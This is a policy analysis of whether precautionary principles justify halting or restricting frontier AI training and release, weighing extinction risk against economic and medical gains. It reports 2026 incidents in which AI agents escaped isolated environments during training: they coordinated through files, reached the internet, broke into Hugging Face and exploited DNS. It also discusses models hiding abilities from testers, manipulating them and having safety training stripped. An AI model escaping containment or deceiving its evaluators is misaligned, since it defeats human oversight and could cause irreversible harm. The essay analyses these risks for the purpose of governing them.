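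Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and could take over society's main decisions. Extinction or permanent disempowerment then has the probability

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>[*p*<sub>3</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)*p*<sub>4</sub>],

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that such AI arrives, *p*<sub>2</sub> that it takes over, *p*<sub>3</sub> that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and *p*<sub>4</sub> that good goals later go wrong and the AI resists correction. If each is 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

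Without claiming to know these probabilities, they ask what a planner with realistic risk aversion would do on behalf of all humanity. They conclude that the planner may refuse to develop such AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. This conclusion changes only if well-being has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make the AI safer.

The refusal depends on the assumption that the largest gains come only with the danger. Growiec and Prettner think growth can explode only if AI takes over, since human decision-makers would otherwise slow the economy down. But they also describe a case in which this kind of AI arrives and people stay in charge, where growth is faster than it would be without the AI and AI poses no risk of extinction. Someone who thinks that case is achievable has a reason to try restricting what AI controls before refusing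 to build it.

### Longer lives

Jones makes an exception for medicine. People quickly tire of extra consumption, but extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take. He finds that if AI greatly reduced death rates, even large risks of extinction could be worth taking.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

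(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

This calculation only compares launching immediately with never launching, so Bostrom isn't recommending a 97 percent risk. In his next model, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the researchers reduce the risk by a tenth each year, then by his formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If researchers could halve the risk every year, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 3.4 percent.

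These results exaggerate the harm of a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so that the average remaining life is 40 years. But he also says 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The real rate is lower because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to roughly 6 percent, even if researchers reduced it by only a tenth each year.

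The model also counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom chose this deliberately and leaves future generations for later work, but the choice largely determines the answer. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, so someone who cares whether humanity continues could reject a gamble that lengthens the average living person's life.

His conclusion is less reckless than the 97 percent figure suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the ability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could then study the system itself. In a version with safety tests, the decision to launch depends on the results. The irreversible-harm principle recommends a similar approach.

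### A taxi ride or an operation

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, prefers a different comparison, in which a family is in a taxi when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes, but no sensible passenger would accept the 1 percent chance that everyone in the car dies.

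Häggström compares the driver to the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He concludes that it is impermissible for companies to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small, and he doesn't think their current tests can show this. Testers can't try every situation, and a capable model might hide its abilities. A model that is good at manipulation could also influence the testers before they discover it is dangerous.

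Neither comparison fits well. The taxi driver's jump would save only five minutes, a trivial benefit next to a cure for cancer. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than the jump, but replies that eight billion lives are at stake instead of a carload. The surgery comparison fits poorly because humanity does not have a fatal disease. Individual people will die without superintelligence, but new generations replace them. In a blog post, *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's support for faster development "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

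A patient can also refuse an operation, whereas nobody can opt out of a superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick would gain from an early launch and the young and healthy from a later one, a conflict that average life expectancy hides. Häggström wants elections in which well-informed voters decide how much AI risk to accept. He doesn't ask for everyone's individual consent, which would give each person a veto over any large project. Elections would settle who makes the decision, but voters would still need a way to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

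### One release at a time

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

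The risks are unlikely to be fully independent. If the 2 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about whether models of this kind are dangerous at all, each safe release is some evidence that they aren't, which lowers the estimated risk of the next similar release. That evidence is much weaker when the next model can do things no earlier model could.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that precaution has a deeper problem, because the principle itself doesn't determine whether to judge a single release or the whole series. As with the policies in Stefánsson's example, releases that each fall below a regulator's threshold can together exceed it. Precaution may favor each release, because its benefits are large and its extra risk is tiny, and still call for caution about all of them together. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to judge the whole series, given their record on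 climate change.

She is right that the precautionary principle doesn't settle whether to judge each release or the whole series, but there is a good reason to judge the series. People care about surviving all the releases, and no regulator would want a rule that companies could evade by dividing one dangerous step into a hundred small ones. In practice, though, nobody can measure a tiny risk from one model well enough to count it towards a limit on the total.

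### What would a halt cost?

A halt on building more capable models would leave the existing ones in use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that useful inventions spread slowly because businesses have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize their work. If so, much of the benefit of today's models is still to come, and a halt that didn't restrict their use would preserve it. A hospital, for example, could still start using an existing model next year and gain just as much from it.

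The gains in the economic models, by contrast, depend on future AI. Jones's 10 percent growth comes from AI that greatly speeds up innovation, and Bostrom's 1,400 years require superintelligence. A temporary halt would delay these gains, and a permanent one would prevent them. Which gains depend on future AI changes as the technology improves, since some that once required a future model are now available from current ones.

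Bostrom expects even AI systems just short of human-level general intelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new medicines must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

Suppose a one-year halt delayed an end to almost all deaths by a year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die because of the delay. Extinction would kill about eight billion. Counting only people alive now, the halt would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the halt had only a one-in-ten chance of causing that delay, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough. But the halt would have to make AI safer, and if researchers learned nothing during the year, the lives would be lost for no benefit.

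### Could a halt cause a catastrophe?

Under Steel's consistency test, the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a halt must not also recommend against it. Bostrom lists many ways a halt could go wrong. Development might move to secret or military projects, or countries might fight over suspected cheating. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, making AI advance dangerously fast afterward. Enforcement might require a repressive global authority, or a temporary halt might become permanent.

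Whether a halt to AI development passes the test depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. If hundreds of thousands of deaths are enough, as they are for Sunstein, a year's delay to medical progress could qualify, and the mechanism by which it would cause those deaths is about as plausible as the mechanism for an AI takeover. A halt would then fail the test. If only extinction or a permanent loss of control counts, delayed cures don't matter, but a halt might still fail because it could lead to war, a sudden jump in AI abilities or permanent tyranny.

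These dangers depend heavily on the kind of halt. A leading company that delays its own model for a few months needs no global enforcement, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A short international halt with inspections carries more risk of conflict, but any route from it to extinction seems less credible than the one through an uncontrolled superintelligence. A permanent worldwide ban is much more likely to fail, and might require inspectors in every country and force against those that refused.

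### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They argue that restrictions on models are a poor defense against misuse, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email could come from an advertiser or a criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people in either case. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI.

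*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later essay by the same two authors, adds that restrictions on AI would not work for long. Governments could control nuclear weapons partly because the weapons require enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer, governments would need to license models and restrict what researchers publish. If a cheaper way of training models then appeared, a society that had relied on those controls would be unprepared.

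Their best example comes from cybersecurity. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools to fix their own systems, and it helped that they had better access to those systems than attackers did. The two authors admit that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that governments have invested too little in resilience because it requires many agencies and industries to work together.

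The argument is strong for harms that people can repair. A company can restore its computers after an attack, but a new pathogen could infect millions before factories had made a vaccine. In that case, even a few months' delay could save many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think government testing before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare.

Resilience is a less convincing response to a loss of control, because people can recover only if they still control the institutions they need to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor call this danger "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that seemed to have a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They also expect an AI that misunderstood instructions to fail at minor tasks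 before anyone trusted it with major ones. A model that could recognize when it was being tested might still do the minor tasks correctly, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that other AI systems can help solve.

If research can settle the question, the irreversible-harm principle favors doing the research before taking any step that nobody could undo if the danger were real. The asteroid was an easy case because astronomers could keep measuring it without bringing it closer.

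Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that some resilience policies would be dangerous if their view of superintelligence is wrong. Early-warning systems, research funding and whistleblower protections would help either way. Making powerful models widely available would help defenders if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend widening access cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can reverse its funding or regulation, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

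## Would the narrowed principles forbid training frontier AI models?

The public cannot misuse a model that nobody has released, so a ban on training needs a separate justification from a ban on release. A training run could lead to catastrophe before any release in three main ways. The model could take harmful actions while its developers are training or testing it. Thieves could steal its weights, the parameters that training produces. Or the run could commit the developer and its rivals to a more dangerous run.

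### Models that act during training

Developers train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that earns high scores. Many of these tasks involve running code or searching for information, so a model may be able to affect other computers long before its training ends.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company had meant to keep the model's agents, copies working on separate tasks, apart from one another, but they communicated by writing files to an internal software service. They also used the service to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face,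 a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as its first pause for safety reasons. Then, on September 20, an agent doing a search task during training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, but the decision on September 20 seems to have taken much longer.

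OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the safeguards that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and a run halts automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no off switch. The automatic halt is probably the more important change, since most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

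Neither incident came close to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require a model to do something like copy itself to outside computers, find the computing power to keep running and resist removal, and also to do great harm. The incidents are evidence for only one step, getting past barriers without permission. This evidence is enough to make the danger a real possibility in Hopster's sense, but nobody can assign a reliable probability to the remaining steps.

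If a dangerous model did spread this way, the harm might be irreversible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites a study of extreme countermeasures such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks even these might fail.

For current models, the precautions are cheap compared with the possible harm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers, so monitoring $500 million of computation would cost about $100 million. At $6 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would be a loss of $6 trillion, so monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than one in 60,000. A pause that cost $1 billion would have to lower it by one in 6,000. Nobody can measure differences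 that small, but after two breakouts in three months, it is hard to believe that monitoring lowers the chance by less than one in 60,000.

The answer changes if a model is capable enough to defeat its containment. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it cannot rule this out and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses. If no available barrier would contain a particular model, the least burdensome adequate precaution is not to train it yet.

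### Stolen weights

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a thief could run the trained model on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training, so a thief doesn't have to wait for training to end.

The harm a theft could do depends on what the stolen model can do that already available models can't. Open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones that a thief would gain little from stealing a model with no dangerous new abilities. But if the model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, its theft could lead to a catastrophe and would be as hard to undo as publishing the weights.

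People can estimate the danger from stolen model weights better than the danger of a model escaping, partly because companies can hire attackers to test their security. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals the weights, and a 1 percent chance that a thief would then use them to kill a million people who would otherwise have lived. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $6 billion at $6 million per life. Security that halved the chance of theft would be worth up to $3 billion, even without a premium for catastrophes.

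*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the research organization RAND's five-level scale of security for AI developers. A developer at level three could probably defend against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need level four or five to defend against a powerful state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached level three.

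Developers should reach the level of security that suits a model's expected abilities before they start training it, because improving defenses afterward cannot recover a copy that someone has already stolen. If they cannot reach that level, they should wait or train a less dangerous model. The risk of theft is a reason to condemn frontier training altogether only if no achievable level of security is good enough.

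### Runs that lead to more runs

A training run can also contribute to a catastrophe even if nothing goes wrong during the run. A successful model attracts investment and customers, and rivals try to catch up. Each step makes further development harder to stop, as with Judge Breyer's half-built projects.

The pressure was visible even after the breakouts of 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither company was stopping. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

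A model that can automate AI research adds a more direct link between one training run and the next. It could find better training methods just by being used, without another large training run. Barnett counts such a model as "catastrophically dangerous" even if it could not hurt anyone itself, because it could help build one that could.

The competition is easy to observe, but nobody knows how much any single training run adds to it, or how likely the series of runs is to end in catastrophe. It is also unclear how much of the process people could undo. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how reversible each one is. He considers better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse. But he considers AI companies' political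 influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections reversible, so some of the pressure to continue could ease.

### The case against frontier training as such

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, because training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody chooses the aims it ends up with. In their view, a system far more capable than people would probably pursue aims that left no room for humans, and nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. They therefore want governments to stop the development of such systems everywhere.

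Anyone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can oppose building it on expected value alone, without a precautionary principle. Such a principle is more useful to someone who finds the argument for that view credible but cannot tell whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 90 percent.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Like strong precaution, this places the burden of proof on developers, but only for superintelligence, so someone could sign the statement and still support training a better model for medical research.

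The prohibition is harder to apply to an actual training run. As Belfield notes, people often discover what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A government would act too late if it waited for proof of superintelligence, but it would stop many harmless runs if it stopped every one that might conceivably produce it.

Barnett argues from option value that governments should protect their ability to halt AI development before they decide whether to use that ability, because nobody can see the point of no return in advance. Governments can restrain training relatively easily while it requires thousands of chips in a few large data centers. Once a dangerous model exists, they also have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

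He proposes measures more modest than a halt, including tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring developers to report their models' abilities and starting talks between the United States and China. He expects these to cost relatively little today. That is plausible for reporting and diplomacy, but limits on selling chips to small buyers would burden researchers and companies with no plans to train a frontier model.

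If nobody can tell where the point of no return is, the next training run might pass it before governments have finished building the monitoring system. The reasoning that supports monitoring could then also justify delaying that run. Whether it does depends on how likely the run is to produce a model that nobody could contain, and on how much would be lost by delaying it.

### Could developers stop a run and delete the model?

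One could reply to the case for a ban that a contained training run is reversible, because the developer can switch it off. The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Containment failed, but people regained control before anyone suffered serious harm.

The required reliability rises steeply with the possible loss. In the earlier example of a project that could lose 300, starting immediately was better only if people had more than about an 87 percent chance of stopping a harmful project in time. If the possible loss were 30,000, they would need more than about a 99.87 percent chance.

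A developer would need about 2,250 successful stops in a row to be 95 percent confident of that figure. OpenAI could probably run that many tests, since it already uses its own models as the attackers. But success against existing models is weaker evidence about the next model, especially if that model is much better at cyberattacks or at recognizing tests. The reply is therefore good only for small increases in ability.

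Deletion has similar limits. An honest developer can delete a dangerous model so that its own staff cannot use it. Barnett argues that the developer could not prove the deletion to anyone else, because training spreads copies across many chips and saved files. Even tamper-proof records would not be enough if someone had extracted the weights from the hardware. A rival government might assume that a copy survived and build its own model in response.

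Even after the weights were deleted, staff would still know how they made the model, and competitors would know that it was possible. Deletion could prevent an accident with that copy, but it would do much less to stop a race.

### What does a run teach?

Another reply is that researchers need to train advanced models to learn how to make them safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, before its release, revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

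If researchers can study a danger only in a more capable model, a year without training might teach them very little and so have little option value.

But the most informative training run need not be the largest. In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. That is close to what the irreversible-harm principle recommends. A small run may not reveal how a model from a larger run would behave, so researchers would still face some risk when they scaled up. But they could stop if the results were bad.

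The developer also has to gain the knowledge in time to use it in deciding on the next training run. A developer that begins the next run before it has understood the last one takes the risk without getting the benefit. The claim that training yields safety knowledge therefore supports increasing size in steps and stopping to study each one, but it gives little support to scaling as fast as competitors do.

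### One run or a policy of scaling?

Small risks add up over training runs as they do over releases. Suppose a regulator allows any run with less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and five developers each carry out four large runs a year, all just below the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent over ten years. To keep the total risk within 1 percent, the regulator could approve only about ten of these runs.

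Even a limit on total risk misses part of the danger if it counts only what happens during each run. Suppose run A has a direct risk of catastrophe of one in 10,000. Its success raises the chance that someone will carry out run B from 60 to 70 percent, and B has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Run A then adds 0.2 percentage points of risk through B, 20 times its direct risk. Run A passes the one-in-1,000 test on its direct risk alone but fails once the regulator includes its effect on B.

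Suppose instead that rivals will almost certainly carry out B anyway, and A raises the chance of B only from 95 to 96 percent. The added risk is 0.02 percentage points, so A passes again. Each company can therefore say, perhaps correctly, that its own restraint would achieve little, even though the companies together create a risk that none of them would accept.

It makes sense to judge whatever the decision-maker can control. A company controls its own training runs, including the later ones it has planned. A government controls the runs in its territory, and a group of governments might control nearly all runs worldwide. The same run can therefore be acceptable as one company's choice and still be part of a policy that governments should reject.

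For the same reason, maximin has different implications for a single company than for governments acting together. For the company, the worst possible outcome may be human extinction whether or not it trains its next model, because a rival could build something similar. In that case, maximin gives the company no reason to stop. Governments acting together could rule out that outcome, so maximin favors a ban for them, provided the ban could not itself lead to something as bad.

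OpenAI's September pause fixed a fault in the company's own containment, which was worthwhile whatever its rivals did, but it could do little about the series as a whole. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was time to build tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries, according to Fortune. OpenAI has also said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until such arrangements exist, nobody can make that decision for the whole series.

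### A ban, a cap or an assessment

A ban on training models more capable than today's would block all three routes to catastrophe from new models, if everyone obeyed it. It would also give up the gains that depend on future models. Because nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it, inspectors would have to measure something other than capability to enforce the ban.

The usual substitute is computing power. Barnett describes an agreement under which states would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. He cites the American and Soviet agreement to inspect each other's nuclear sites as a precedent, though a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a missile.

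A cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, restrict research into better methods, or both. Enforcing research restrictions might mean tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, the cap would be useless.

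Belfield uses a computing threshold to decide which training runs deserve a closer look. The common threshold in 2024 was 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and he expected it to rise so that only the few largest runs stayed above it. A rising threshold would keep the burden on small developers low but would not limit how capable models become.

Under his proposal, developers would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. The argument would cover the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights and the plans for testing it. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they do with rocket launches, and could refuse if not satisfied that the risk was low enough.

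A developer has since supported the idea. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to foresee. An assessment made only at the start would therefore miss a lot, so assessors would need to look again at fixed points during the run and have the power to stop it.

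| Measure | Model acts during training | Theft of weights | Pressure for more runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more capable models | Prevents it in new models | Prevents theft of new models | Removes most of it if all major states join | Gives up future gains |
| Compute cap | Prevents it in models above the cap | Prevents theft of models above the cap | Slows the series | Better methods erode it |
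| Assessment of each large run | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk | Has little effect unless assessors count later runs | Abilities are hard to predict |

Assessment is the cheapest of the three, and it is probably adequate against accidents and theft for models that developers can contain. It does much less to address competition. Barnett's measures would help with that by keeping a cap or a ban possible later.

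### Which runs fail?

The narrowed principles do not condemn every frontier run, but some runs fail on modest assumptions and others only on strong ones.

| Training run | Result |
|---|---|
| Well below the frontier | Passes, unless a new method could make the model unexpectedly capable |
| At the frontier, with open internet access or little monitoring | Fails, because the missing safeguards are cheap |
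| At the frontier, with strong containment and security | Passes if the barriers are likely to hold and the next step in ability is small |
| Likely to produce a model that could greatly help bioweapon makers, with poorly protected weights | Fails until the developer improves its security |
| Likely to produce a model that automates most AI research | Fails if governments could no longer monitor or stop what followed |
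| Intended to produce superintelligence | Fails under the ruin test, and under maximin if a ban is safer |

The run that automates AI research is the hardest to judge. People who expect progress to stay slow enough for governments to react could allow it with close monitoring, but those who think it could quickly lead to models beyond human control should apply the irreversible-harm principle now, because deleting the model or imposing a cap later would not reliably restore the choice.

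Taleb and colleagues would require near-certain proof of safety before a training run intended to produce superintelligence, and no developer can give it. A regulator who compares expected values could still allow the run, but only if they estimated that the risk was low or the benefits were very high. Containment and assessment might satisfy Steel's rule for today's models, but not for a model that could defeat them.

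The narrowed principles rule out a policy of scaling without limit more easily than they rule out most single training runs. Each run adds to the total risk, so the policy fails if a regulator sets a maximum for that total and doubts that the risk per run will shrink fast enough to keep the total below it. So far, developers have been adding safeguards while models get better at breaking through them, and nobody has shown which is improving faster.

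## Which uses and releases of AI models would they forbid?

A model that was safe to train can still be dangerous to use or publish. Its developer can let customers send it requests over the internet, give it control of equipment, keep it for in-house research or publish its weights. These choices differ in how much the developer could undo if the model turned out to be dangerous.

| Use, from easiest to hardest to undo | What people can stop | What remains afterward |
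|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | All further use | Answers that users already have |
| Agents in critical systems | The agent, if operators have another way to run the system | Damage already done |
| Internal deployment for AI research | The model | Its discoveries, and newer models it helped to build |
| Open-weight release | Almost nothing | Every copy |

The order can change in particular cases. For example, letting a capable model run a reactor's cooling system could do more lasting harm than publishing a weak model's weights.

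To apply the narrowed principles, regulators have to ask whether a use could credibly lead to catastrophe, and whether restricting it would prevent enough harm to outweigh the drawbacks. They also have to check that the restriction could not itself lead to a catastrophe.

### Publishing the weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or ban those users, or repair a faulty safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how well open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

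Suppose publishing a model could lead to $10 trillion of harm, and a year's delay would cost $10 billion if the model were harmless. These figures are only illustrative. By the *d*/(*d* + *H*) formula for option value, delay is better than publishing now if the probability of harm is above

10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1 percent.

At a probability of 1 percent, the delay would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion at an expected cost of $9.9 billion.

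This assumes that a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer would keep the weights private if it is. If tests caught only half of all dangerous models, the threshold would rise to about 0.2 percent. If nobody tested the model, the delay would only postpone the harm.

The tests also have to cover what other people could turn the model into. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe research in which people removed the safety training from an open-weight model for under $200. So even if a model refuses dangerous requests in the developer's tests, modified copies may comply. Toh and Jain argue that evaluating the original reveals little about its derivatives, which people can retrain, combine with other models or connect to tools. Testers can try the most obvious changes before release, but not every change someone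 might make in the next ten years.

Whether $10 trillion is credible depends on the danger. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users received the update. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views after a wave of serious software flaws became public that October. This is good evidence that open-weight models can help attackers. But $10 trillion is almost 500 times the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2025, and companies can repair much of the damage from an attack. An engineered pandemic could plausibly cost that much, so the example better fits a model that might help someone start a pandemic than one that is only good at hacking.

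Delay also deprives people of benefits. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for some kinds of safety research, and that no provider can change or withdraw them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use an open-weight model to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a phone signal. That model fits on a phone, though, so a delay limited to frontier models would not affect it.

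### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

A developer that hosts a model can limit how it is used and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so a delay would prevent less harm. Suppose the same model could still lead to $10 trillion of harm, but the developer would notice in time to prevent 99 percent of it. That would leave $100 billion of harm, so delaying hosted access would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeded about 9 percent. If the developer could prevent only 90 percent of the harm, the threshold would be about 1 percent.

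Hosted access therefore passes much more easily than open-weight release, but how easily depends on the kind of misuse. A criminal who uses a model to send fraudulent emails has to keep using it, and the developer can cut off the account. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few answers, which the developer cannot take back. Hosted access to a model that can give such help passes only if the safeguards stop those answers before they go out.

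A developer also has to notice the problem and act on it. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those models were running under the company's control.

### What if someone else publishes an equivalent model?

A developer might object that withholding a model achieves little if people can soon download a similar one, but how soon they can do so depends on what counts as similar.

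In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' general abilities on December 3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap was wider for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which summarizes Epoch AI's work, warns that some of Epoch AI's scores come from only a few tests.

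The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so a developer's true lead may be longer.

Suppose an equivalent open-weight model will appear in three months whatever the developer does. Withholding a dangerous model would then prevent only the harm that people could avoid by using those three months to prepare, for example by fixing software or stocking vaccines. But the delay would also cost less, because people could use the other model once it appeared. If the cost builds up evenly over the year, it falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion.

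| Situation | Harm that delay could prevent | Cost of delay | Delay wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent appears | $10 trillion | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Equivalent in three months, and preparation avoids a tenth of the harm | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Equivalent in three months, and preparation avoids a hundredth of the harm | $100 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Equivalent in three months, and preparation doesn't help | None | $2.5 billion | Never |

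The objection therefore depends on the claim that nobody could use the extra time. That claim is probably false for cyberattacks. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The claim is more plausible for a new pathogen, since three months may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Quick imitation also makes publishing first less valuable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. It argues that countries should not give up safety permanently for a lead that disappears within months. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to publish before its rivals.

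As with training, the answer also depends on who decides. For governments that controlled all the likely publishers, the threshold would go back to about 0.1 percent.

### Agents in critical systems

Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one only gives advice and the other acts. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0, a system only responds to prompts. At level 2, it carries out multi-step plans, but people check its work along the way. At level 3, it acts for long periods with authority over things outside itself, and at level 4, it can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it is deployed.

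An electricity company might use a model to manage its network. At level 2, the model might propose shutting down a power line and an engineer would approve it. At level 3, the model would shut down the line itself, and a series of mistakes could black out a region before anyone understood what was happening. The company could then disconnect the model, but any deaths of patients whose ventilators had stopped would be irreversible.

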